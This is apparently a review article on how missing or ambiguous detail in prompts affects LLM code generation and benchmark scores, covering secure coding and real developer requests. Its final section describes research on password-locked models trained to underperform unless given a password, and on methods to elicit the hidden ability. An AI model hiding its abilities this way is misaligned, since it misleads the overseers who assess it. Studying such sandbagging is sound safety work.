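The inequality changes direction in the second step because log(1 − ε) is negative. If a second reading appears in 1% of samples and the accepted risk of missing it is 5%, k must be at least log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1, so 299 samples are enough. The next table applies the formula to smaller numbers of samples and gives the costs of running Sonnet 4.5 on all 378 MBPP+ tasks.

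| Programs per task | Rarest second reading they would reveal with 95% confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One that appears 45% of the time | $6.52 |
| 10 | 26% | $13.04 |
| 25 | 11% | $32.60 |
| 299 | 1% | about $390 |

Ten samples can easily miss a reading that the model produces one time in ten. With the original MBPP+ prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of agreement on a wrong behaviour fell from 19.6% with five samples to 8.5% with 25. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 also reduced the rate, from 15.1% to 10.3%, without requiring more samples.

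The reported shares suggest that the samples may not have been fully independent. Sonnet 4.5's programs all behaved alike on 86.5% of the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks after five samples, 59.8% after ten and 52.6% after 25. With independent samples, tasks with a common second reading should drop out early, so each further five samples should lower the share by less than the previous five. Instead, the second five lowered it by about twice as much as the first. Programs written in the same session may have resembled each other, for example because a provider stored and reused responses. Richter and Papadakis spread their requests over several sessions and accounts to reduce that risk, but the figures for five and ten samples may still overstate the agreement.

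Taking more samples also cannot reveal an interpretation that the model never writes, even if it is the one the user meant. The formula covers only the programs a model would write. If Sonnet 4.5 always includes decimals when it looks for the maximum, 299 samples will all include them, just as ten would.

### Asking a question when the programs disagree

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, used disagreement between programs to decide when a model should ask the user something. Their example is the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify ascending or descending order. The method has four steps:

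1. A model writes some test inputs, and software makes many more by small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs, and the software runs them on these inputs.
3. If any outputs differ, the model compares the programs, works out which part of the request they read differently and asks about it. If all outputs match, it asks nothing.
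4. The user's answer goes into the prompt, and the model writes the final program.

In one experiment, ten people answered the method's questions, and GPT-4's pass@1 on a cleaned version of MBPP rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The method avoids asking questions when a request is already clear. But Mu and colleagues say they assume that an unclear request will lead to programs that behave differently, so the method can't ask about a choice that the model makes the same way every time.

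*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, which rewrites the prompt instead of asking the user. It groups the programs in the same way but also checks them against any examples in the prompt. In one task, the program must delete "repeating" connections from a network. If the connections are A–B, A–B and B–C, this could mean deleting both copies of A–B or only the second. The prompt's example supported deleting both, but all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 deleted only the second.

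ClarifyGPT would not have asked a question here because the programs agreed with each other. SpecFix detected that the programs contradicted the example and corrected one of them until it gave the right output. It then had the model find the smallest change to the text that would favour the corrected program over the old one. With the resulting sentence, "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", DeepSeek-V3 wrote the correct program.

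Across HumanEval+ and MBPP+, SpecFix changed 24% of the prompts and raised pass@1 over all tasks by 4.3 points. Prompts repaired by one model also improved other models' scores, so the new wording was probably clearer in general. However, if all the programs misread a prompt in the same way, SpecFix can catch the error only when the prompt contains an example that the programs contradict. For a one-line request without examples, it too can detect a problem only when the programs disagree with each other.

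Richter and Papadakis measured how much this matters in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1-mini. Whenever ten programs disagreed, the model asked a question, and another model that knew the intended program answered it. This continued until all the programs agreed.

| Damaged prompts | Pass@1 without questions | Pass rate after questions | Pass@1 with the original prompts | Wrong answer without any question |
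|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 23.0% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 32.3% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 31.9% |

Asking questions recovered most of the loss on HumanEval+, but the score on ambiguous MBPP+ tasks stayed 24.5 points below the original. Much of that gap comes from the 23.0% of ambiguous tasks (last column) where the programs agreed on a wrong behaviour from the start, which ended the conversation before the user could correct anything. These tasks make up nearly half of the final failures.

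In the other failures, GPT-4.1-mini did ask a question, but the answer didn't lead to the right program. The model can only ask about differences between the programs. If two programs for the "maximum value" task both include decimals and differ only on an empty list, it will ask about empty lists, and an honest answer won't mention decimals.

Richter and Papadakis also report that agreement on a wrong behaviour rose from 23.0% to 48.7% of the ambiguous tasks as the conversations went on. A conversation stops only when all the programs agree, so by the end every failure is unanimous, and the 48.7% is the share of tasks that did not end in success. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the questions misled the model.

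The simulation probably overstates how well the method works in one respect. The answering model knew the correct program and might have revealed more than a real user would, as GPT-4.1's hints did in Zi and colleagues' experiment.

### When the model can't solve the task anyway

A model can consistently give the same wrong answer even when the prompt is clear. If it has learned only one approach to a hard problem, it may use that approach and fail every time.

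LiveCodeBench supports this explanation. Its problem statements are detailed, and the ones in this experiment appeared after the models' training data ended. With the original prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's ten programs agreed on a wrong behaviour in 32.4% of the tasks, which is more than half of the tasks it never solved. Damaging the prompts barely changed the rate, to 31.9%. If ambiguity had caused the agreement, removing information should have made it more common. Most of these failures are therefore better evidence about the model than about the prompt. Some may not involve a shared idea, because programs that all crash or run out of time could look alike to the software.

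On MBPP+, where the tasks are easy, the comparison supports the other explanation. Removing requirements from the prompts raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate from 11.1% to 32.3%. The model was no less able, so the increase of about 21 points must come from the prompts, either because they had become ambiguous or because they now described a different task. On HumanEval+ the rate rose from 3.0% to 11.0%.

Even the 11.1% with the original MBPP+ prompts is partly due to flaws in the benchmark. Richter and Papadakis list a dozen original MBPP tasks that they found ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory when they read them, including the "maximum value" task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can surely find the largest whole number in a list, so its failure on that task shows only that its usual reading of the prompt differs from the one the task's author intended.

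For a single task, a researcher can tell the two causes apart by adding the missing requirement to the prompt and running the model again. Counting how many samples agree can't distinguish them, because both causes make the samples agree.

### Security, a requirement users seldom state

Most requests for a program also don't say how it should resist attack. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. The specifications describe only what the code should do. One set of hidden tests checks that it works, and another carries out the attack.

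In one task, the program must import an archive whose entries are written in YAML, a text format for data. Kimi K3 used the standard loading function of a Java library. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because that function creates any kind of object named in the uploaded file, which can let an attacker into the system. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader, which reads ordinary files just as well. The specification permitted either, so the choice depended on what each model writes by default.

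Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Wu and colleagues then reran four agents with one extra sentence in every prompt, which asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working code, without → with the reminder | Working and secure code, without → with the reminder |
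|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

The sentence contains no information about any particular flaw, yet it nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Sol must already have known how to avoid many of the vulnerabilities it left in its code when nobody mentioned security. Its score of 24.7% without the sentence therefore underestimates how much it knows about secure code, though it is a fair estimate of what users would get if they didn't think to mention security.

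The reminder helped most where the defence is standard good programming. With it, three of the four models secured about half of the tasks that involved memory errors, file paths or unsafe loading of data. They still secured almost none of the tasks in which a program reveals private data or an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses it should refuse. Those defences require the agent to know which data is private and which addresses are off limits, and neither the specification nor the reminder includes that information. A human programmer might also have to ask, so low scores on these tasks are weak evidence of missing skill. These tasks also account for only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities.

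More detail about the program's ordinary behaviour did not make the code safer. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The function tasks have the most detailed descriptions, but no agent wrote secure code more often on these than on the large rebuilds. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function leads the agent to reproduce the original, flawed version. The tasks differ in size as well as in detail, so the comparison can't show that detail makes code less secure.

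Older models gained less from general reminders. In *Broken by Default* (2026), an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow lowered the average share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8% across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used only 50 prompts, so GPT-4o's 8-point improvement amounts to four programs.

Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, give an example of how a reminder to write secure code can fail. They asked the open model QwQ 32B for a function that welcomes a user by name on a web page. An attacker could enter code as a name, and the page would run it. When the prompt also asked for secure code, the model's reasoning addressed security, but the only safeguard it added was to remove blank spaces around the name. The function needed to convert special characters so that a browser would display them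 as text.

Wang and colleagues also found that security instructions lowered the scores of two OpenAI models on LiveCodeBench, by 4.1% for o4-mini and 6.2% for o3. LiveCodeBench's contest problems involve no attackers, so the instructions could only distract the models. The newer agents in the table above lost little or no correctness on tasks where security matters. A security reminder therefore doesn't have to make code less correct, although the two results come from different models and tasks.

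### Naming the risk

A more specific prompt can identify the security risk. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three prompts on 186 feature requests for real Python projects. Human programmers had introduced a vulnerability when they implemented each of these features. The agent was Claude 4 Sonnet in a scaffold called SWE-agent.

| Security guidance in the prompt | Working code | Working and secure code |
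|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| General instruction to pick likely risks from a list, then write the code | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| The actual type of vulnerability, named | 55.4% | 15.1% |

When the prompt named the risk, the code was secure for about six more tasks than with the general reminder, but about three fewer programs worked. Only the agent that picked its own risks lost 7 points in correctness, although the paper's introduction attributes that loss to both of the more specific strategies. This agent chose about seven types of vulnerability per task, when the tasks had one on average, and it often missed the right one. Defending against the irrelevant ones may have interfered with its work on the requested feature.

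Even the least specific prompt included a reminder, so this experiment doesn't show the effect of adding one. Wu and colleagues measured that effect, but their prompts never named the risk. The two studies therefore don't show whether a current model that gains 20 points from a general reminder would gain much more from a specific one.

Even with information about the type of danger, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working programs that were insecure almost three-quarters of the time. One task from the web framework Django shows what else an agent might need. The function checks a password, but the agent's version returned immediately if an account had no usable password. An attacker could measure the faster response and learn which usernames exist. The secure version performs a fake check so that both cases take about the same time.

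A prompt could state the goal that the response time must not reveal whether an account exists, or it could specify the fake check as the method. Either instruction would be far more specific than the name of a vulnerability type, but a user who could write it would already have found the flaw.

Guidance can also come from an agent's earlier mistakes rather than from the user. *PRECEPT* (2026) reports that agents that fix a vulnerability often introduce the same type again in a later session, and that published secure-coding principles don't reliably prevent this. With a set of principles that evolves, repeat flaws fell from 26.7% to 11.5% while pass@1 held steady.

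## Requests from real users compared with benchmark prompts

People who ask a model for code usually leave out details that a benchmark prompt contains. In a 2026 comparison, seven models solved about 6 percentage points fewer tasks when the prompts resembled requests that developers type. For bug fixes, most of the loss came from leaving out the program's intended behavior.

### What beginners type

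*How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,666 prompts from 33 learners aged 10 to 17 who were new to Python. The learners worked through 45 small tasks, with each task's description on the screen, and could send Codex any prompt they liked.

Learners copied 864 of the prompts, just over half, from the task description, in whole or in part. Of the 802 they wrote themselves, 335 reworded the task accurately, 223 left out details or were vague, 41 misinterpreted the task and 71 were unrelated to it. One vague prompt was "check variable", with no condition to check. Another was "go back to top", from a learner who wanted a loop. Eighty-six prompts resembled pseudocode. To find the largest number in a list, one learner typed "for n in numbers, if n > l, set l to n", while others asked for the largest number.

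The researchers then judged the code that each kind of prompt produced. Their counts for this comparison differ slightly from the ones above.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Share that produced high-quality code |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the description | 864 | 81% |
| Reworded accurately | 354 | 72% |
| Reworded with less detail | 225 | 46% |
| Similar to pseudocode | 89 | 63% |

When learners wrote less detailed prompts, Codex added code they had not specified in 66 of 225 cases (29%), compared with 7% for copied prompts. Across all prompts, about a third of these additions were wrong and had to be removed.

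Prompts that resembled pseudocode produced worse code than copied descriptions, but this doesn't show that detail about the method makes code worse. A beginner's steps can be wrong. The learners also chose when to write steps, so the different kinds of prompt probably came from different tasks. The large share of copied prompts is also peculiar to a classroom, where a teacher has already written the description, whereas a developer who finds a new bug has to write one.

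### Missing information or the wrong words

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied 1,749 prompts that an earlier project had collected from 80 students, each of whom had completed one programming course. For each task, the student saw a function's signature and three to five tests, and wrote a description of the function. A Codex model received the signature and the description but not the tests. If its code failed a test, the student could edit the description and try again.

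One task is to compute a grocery bill. Six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves at 3.50 come to 14.43. With 7% tax, the total is 14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401, which must be rounded to 15.44 to pass the test. One student's first prompt described the multiplication, the sum and the tax, but not the rounding, and the code failed. After the student added a sentence about two decimal places, the code passed.

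Students and teachers had often blamed such failures on vocabulary, since beginners don't describe code the way experts do. Lucchetti and colleagues tested this by taking 953 prompts and replacing the terms for 12 programming concepts with other terms that students used, one concept at a time. Two Llama 3.1 models then wrote 200 programs for each version. Replacing informal terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the results.

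Some informal terms did lower the scores, including "set" for a list and "print" for returning a value, but these terms are also wrong. A Python set discards duplicates, and printing a value doesn't return it. A model that follows such a prompt literally will write a different program, so the replacement changed the detail about the goal.

The other explanation is missing information. Experienced teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that a prompt for each of 33 tasks should contain. Across 303 sequences of student attempts, the last prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing.

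Many students reworded a failing prompt without adding anything. When their edits led back to a failure they had already seen, they eventually solved the task in only 30% of cases, compared with 72% otherwise. Students escaped such a loop 44 times, and 33 of those escapes came when they added a clue or gave more detail about an existing one. Similarly, the younger learners in Kazemitabaar's study repeated or slightly reworded a prompt 164 times, but added meaningful detail to a reworded one only 13 times.

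The difference between 86% and 40% probably overstates the effect of a missing clue. The teachers drew up their lists of clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, so successful prompts were likely to match the lists. Students who understood a task well may also have written clearer prompts in other ways. Lucchetti and colleagues' statement that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail" is too strong, given the 40% success rate. Some incomplete prompts worked because the function's name supplied the missing fact, and others because the student had written the tests' answers into the prompt. The vocabulary experiment is better evidence because it changed only certain words in each prompt. It makes wording an unlikely main cause of failure, which leaves missing information as the best available explanation.

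### What developers ask coding agents to do

Unlike students doing an exercise, professional developers usually work with an agent over many prompts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected records of such work from open-source developers who installed Entire.io's logging tool and published the logs with their code. By September 2026, the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts from over 700 projects. The number of sessions had more than tripled since the first release in April.

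A language model sorted the prompts by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Understand existing code | 18.2% |
| Work with git, which tracks changes to code | 12.6% |
| Create new code | 12.1% |
| Debug | 12.1% |
| Restructure code, write tests or connect systems | The remaining 13.5% |
| Other | 31.5% |

Repository benchmarks such as SWE-bench mainly test debugging and writing new code, which make up about a quarter of these prompts. A model's score on these benchmarks doesn't directly measure how well it explains code, the most common specific request.

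The average session has about 13 prompts, so the first one doesn't have to contain everything. Developers often add or correct something after they see the agent's work. They pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that the code was broken. Claude Code, the agent in most of the sessions, stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. Agents asked more often, in 6.8% of turns, when the prompt required them to write code.

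Agents can reasonably ask few questions, because the median turn lasts about 20 seconds, many requests leave nothing to ask about, and an agent can find some answers in the codebase. But since agents ask few questions and users correct them often, users seem to supply much of the missing detail only after the agent has done the wrong thing.

The 46% is a rough figure because it includes users who changed their minds, and because the model that labelled the prompts agreed with human judges on whether a prompt was pushback in only 79% of the cases they checked. The developers are also self-selected, since they chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. Sessions in which a developer abandoned the agent's work entirely are usually missing from the dataset.

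### What the first request leaves out

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark prompts with real requests from an earlier version of SWE-chat, which had 5,851 sessions. They took the first prompt of each session and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or a bug fix. They then discarded 871 of these, mostly because software had written them. This left 718 requests typed by people, 427 about bugs and 291 about new features.

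The discarded prompts included 523 plans that Claude Code had drafted, a third of the 1,589. Agents therefore often start from a model's plan, which is probably more detailed than what the user first typed. The 718 requests show how people write, but they don't represent everything that agents receive.

GPT-5.4 labelled the information in these requests and in 1,229 prompts from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, using categories from GitHub's forms for reporting issues.

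| Category | What it contains | Real requests | Benchmark prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bug fixes** | | | |
| Problem statement | What goes wrong | 99.8% | 100% |
| Desired behaviour | What should happen instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps | How to trigger the fault | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment | Software versions, operating system | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Additional information | Links, dates and anything else | 26.9% | 47.8% |
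| **Feature requests** | | | |
| Problem statement | The feature wanted | 99.7% | 100% |
| Motivation | Why the user wants it | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Additional information | Links, dates and anything else | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Of the real requests, 88% consist of a problem statement, alone or with only additional information, compared with 7% of the benchmark prompts. Kim and colleagues give "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" as an illustration. Most real requests (87%) are written casually, while most benchmark prompts (94%) are written formally.

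Some of the real requests are long, and the average is 1,427 characters, only 15% fewer than the shortest of the repository benchmarks that Kim and colleagues measured. Developers may paste in long error messages, which would raise the average without stating what the program should do. The two kinds of prompt differ mostly in the kind of information they contain, which a comparison of length doesn't show.

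### Why benchmark prompts contain so much

One reason for the difference is that benchmark designers removed vague prompts on purpose. The original SWE-bench used issues much as people had filed them, and many turned out to be unfair tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task's description and tests from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe), and a task was removed if any of them gave either one a 2 or 3.

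The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. They removed 68.3% in all, and SWE-bench Verified comes from the rest.

One of the faulty tasks concerns scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires the function to display a warning in the exact words that the project's developers agreed on later, in a discussion the model isn't given. Even a better model would fail unless it had memorised the warning, because the prompt doesn't indicate the wording.

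With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the screened ones. Scores rose partly because the screened set had a larger share of easy tasks, but they also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed many tasks that were impossible as written. The screening also made the benchmark less like ordinary use, because a developer's first request would often fail it.

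It also missed many faults. In February 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the hardest tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found that 82 had the flaws described earlier. By then GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and no longer measured progress in real software development. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

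SWE-bench Pro adds detail to its prompts to try to prevent mismatches between prompts and tests. Each task comes with a list of requirements that the tests check, and some also come with details such as function signatures. Such a list could have supplied the missing function name get_annotation, but it also makes the prompt even less like what a developer is likely to type.

These additions didn't prevent broken tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its software had flagged 200 of the 731 tasks and human reviewers had flagged 249. More detail can't make a task fair if it contradicts the tests, as in one task where, according to The Decoder, the prompt asked for a single space and the hidden test expected two.

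### How much the shorter requests lowered scores

To measure the effect of the missing information, Kim and colleagues rewrote benchmark tasks and kept their tests. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each prompt into the categories above, so the team could leave out whole categories. It then rewrote the remaining text as casual instructions, without changing code, error messages or file paths. The team needed tasks with information in every category, because they did not want to invent any. For 101 bug reports that lacked only environment information, they took that information from the software container in which the agent runs.

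After quality checks, 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests remained, for a total of 381 tasks. For the main test, 278 tasks kept only the problem statement and 103 also kept the additional information, roughly the same proportions as in the real requests of these two kinds.

One of the rewritten prompts asks the agent to fix an error about a duplicate glossary term, "caused by different casing". The prompt gives the cause but doesn't specify whether the software should accept the two spellings as separate terms or merge them. Either change would remove the error, but the hidden tests may accept only one.

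Seven models attempted each task three times with the original prompt and three times with the rewritten one. They all used the same simple scaffold, which lets a model run shell commands for up to 100 steps.

| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts | Change in points | Rank, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | 1 → 1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | 2 → 3 |
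| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | 3 → 4 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | 4 → 2 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | 6 → 6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | 7 → 7 |

Every model's resolution rate fell, by 6.4 points on average. The rate fell by 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests. Most of the models took slightly more steps with the rewritten prompts, possibly because they searched the codebase for what was missing, but the extra steps didn't make up for the loss.

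The average loss is much smaller than the 22 points that the seven models tested by Larbi and colleagues lost on HumanEval when a description was incomplete. A likely explanation is that an agent in a repository can read the surrounding code, while a model given a single function's description has only that description, but the models and the edits also differ.

The change in ranking is weaker evidence than the fall in scores. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, but only 1.7 points separated second place from fifth with the original prompts. With the rewritten prompts, it leads Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus by half a point, or about two tasks.

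Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points in the gap between these two models (p = 0.040), counting a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. In the average scores shown above, the shift is only 1.5 points. The seven models form 21 pairs, and about one of those pairs would show a shift this significant by chance even if the wording never affected the order. The result is a reason not to choose between closely matched models by their benchmark rank, but it doesn't establish that MiMo V2.5 Pro handles sparse requests better than Qwen3.7 Plus.

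### Which details mattered

Kim and colleagues next removed one category at a time and tested the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models. The table shows the average of the four models' individual resolution rates.

| Contents of the prompt | Average resolution rate |
|---|---|
| **Bug fixes** | |
| Original wording | 56.3% |
| All five categories, casual style | 56.3% |
| Additional information removed | 54.5% |
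| Environment removed as well | 55.1% |
| Reproduction steps removed as well | 54.4% |
| Desired behaviour removed as well | 46.4% |
| **Feature requests** | |
| Original wording | 44.2% |
| All three categories, casual style | 42.4% |
| Additional information removed | 43.0% |
| Motivation removed as well | 39.6% |

For bug fixes, the score hardly changed until the team removed the description of the desired behaviour, which lowered it by 8.0 points. Each of the four models lost 7 to 9 points, more than chance would plausibly explain. The two DeepSeek models also attempted the tasks with other combinations of categories. Including the desired behaviour raised their scores by 6 to 10 points in every combination.

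Part of this effect may come from how SWE-bench Pro's prompts are built. Kim and colleagues merged its lists of requirements into the problem descriptions before sorting the sentences into categories. For a bug fix, a requirement fits best under desired behaviour, so removing that category probably removed some of the exact conditions that the tests check. A developer who adds one sentence about the expected result might therefore gain less than 8 points. Adding it is still good advice, because a bug can have several fixes and the developer may want only one of them.

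Feature requests lost less, perhaps because a description of a new feature already states what the program should do. Motivation added 3.4 points on average, but most of that came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gained 7.1. The other three models gained 1.8 to 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues call the effect significant in their abstract, but by one of their own tests, an average effect this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. When the prompt also contained additional information, V4 Flash gained only 2.6 points from motivation. The "up to 7 points" in their summary is one model's best result, and a typical gain is probably smaller.

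Reproduction steps and environment information had no measurable benefit on average. This may be because the agent could run the program and inspect the installed software itself, and in some tasks the environment information had come from the agent's own container. A developer whose computer differs from the agent's might still need to describe it. Reproduction steps may also be essential for a few bugs that are hard to trigger, and an average over 192 tasks would hide this.

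On average, rewriting a full prompt in a casual style made no difference for bug fixes and lowered scores by 1.8 points for feature requests. None of the eight comparisons, one for each combination of model and task type, was statistically significant. This agrees with Lucchetti and colleagues' finding that correcting students' vocabulary didn't help, although the studies' participants, models and tasks have little in common. Informal language seems to do little harm if the prompt still contains the necessary information.

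Developers usually leave out the desired behaviour, which is the most useful category of detail. Only 5.4% of the real bug requests stated it, while 26.9% contained additional information. In the experiment, a problem statement with the desired behaviour led to scores 4 to 6 points higher than one with additional information. An agent could ask for the expected result before it starts, which would be more useful than asking about software versions.

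An earlier benchmark, *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), also rewrote repository tasks as the kind of message that developers send. As Kim and colleagues point out, it changed several properties of each prompt at once, so a lower score can't be traced to any one of them. There is no reason to expect the same loss on both benchmarks. In RealSWE, removing the desired behaviour lowered the score by 8 points, while removing the other three optional categories together lowered it by about 2. Two rewrites could therefore look equally realistic, yet one could lower the score several times as much as the other because it left out the desired behaviour. Different models, scaffolds and tasks would add to the difference between the benchmarks.

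### How well the 6.4 points describe real use

Some features of the RealSWE experiment make the loss look larger than it would be for a developer. Each agent received one prompt and nobody answered its questions, whereas the developers in SWE-chat later corrected their agents. When a developer can do that, a missing detail may lead to an extra round of work instead of a failed task. Developers can also write standing instructions for a project in a file that the agent reads, and an earlier conversation may already have settled what they want. The rewritten prompts contained neither. They also never stated the desired behaviour or motivation, though about one in eight real requests contains more than a problem statement and additional information.

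Both source benchmarks contain tasks that a model could not solve from any fair reading of the prompt, which makes the loss look smaller. If a quarter of the 381 tasks fail with both wordings, the loss of 6.4 points over all tasks becomes 8.5 points (6.4 / 0.75) over the remaining ones.

Memorised solutions could also hide some of the loss, since a model that has memorised a fix doesn't need the prompt to describe the desired behaviour. OpenAI didn't test the seven models in RealSWE for memorised fixes, but the models may well have seen the same public projects in training. They would have no memorised fixes for a company's private code, so a vague request could lower their performance more there.

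A language model also wrote the casual versions. Human reviewers checked 100 of them and a second model checked the rest, and found no serious changes of meaning. But the casual versions are still rewritten issue reports rather than real requests. They may describe the fault more precisely than a developer in a hurry would, because the original problem statements came from people filing careful reports for strangers. The tasks that qualified had unusually complete reports and were harder than the excluded tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 53.9% of the qualifying tasks with the original prompts, compared with 63.0% of the excluded ones.

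Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models available, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, which might work out more of the missing detail from the codebase. The results for the seven tested models give no sign that stronger models lose less, since DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, lost 15% of its original score and MiniMax M3, the weakest, lost 12%.

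## Tests on models trained to hide an ability

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so researchers can't measure how far its score with a given prompt falls short of it. They get around this by training a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can then measure how close other methods come, without the password, to the model's score with it. In the main comparison of these methods, from 2025, prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. For writing code, only further training recovered it from the model with the more robust password lock.

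### The score with the password as a target

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. For their coding test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write like a much weaker model when the prompt lacked the password. The tasks came from a pool of 3,837 problems that GPT-4 could solve.

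They also distinguished between exhibiting an ability and possessing it, a distinction that applies to ordinary prompts. A model exhibits an ability if it does a task well when asked in the usual way. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. By this standard, the prompts in which Zi and colleagues spelled out a parallel algorithm are closer to pasting in the dictionary.

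A password tells the model nothing about the task, so any improvement it brings must come from ability the model already had. The share of the hidden ability that another method recovers is

share recovered = (score with the method − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a locked model solves 20% of the tasks without the password and 60% with it, a new prompt that raises the score from 20% to 50% recovers 30 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 75%. The remaining 10 points are the elicitation gap, which researchers can only estimate for an ordinary model.

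Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. On code, fine-tuning on a handful of correct programs recovered most of the hidden ability, and using 512 examples was not much better than using four. They did not try to make their models resist clever prompts, so they considered the models a poor test of prompting.

### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) directly compared prompting and fine-tuning. The prompting techniques included adding solved examples to the prompt and writing the first words of the model's answer for it. The paper also tested activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs.

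They used two kinds of locked model. One had a plain lock, like Greenblatt and colleagues' models. The other had extra training that also changed its internal computations when the password was missing, which made it harder to unlock. The locked models they released include versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. In a second task, the models had to write code.

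On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering failed. On the code task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the model trained to hide it more robustly. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning where possible, and their results also suggest that combining techniques works better than using one alone.

### How much each method recovered in later tests

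In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) retested the locked Mistral models on multiple-choice questions. The instruct model, unlike the base model, had been trained to follow instructions before it was locked. The table shows the share of correct answers without the password.

| Method | Plain lock, base | Plain lock, instruct | Sturdier lock, base | Sturdier lock, instruct |
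|---|---|---|---|---|
| First words of the answer supplied | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning of a small added part | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |

Prompting clearly beat fine-tuning on the plain lock, but Niyigaba and colleagues appear to have fine-tuned on only four examples, as in their main experiment. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to recover most of the ability on multiple-choice questions. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points across the five runs of full fine-tuning on the base model with the plain lock. The table therefore shows that prompting can beat a very small amount of fine-tuning, but not that it beats fine-tuning done properly, so it doesn't contradict the advice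 to prefer fine-tuning.

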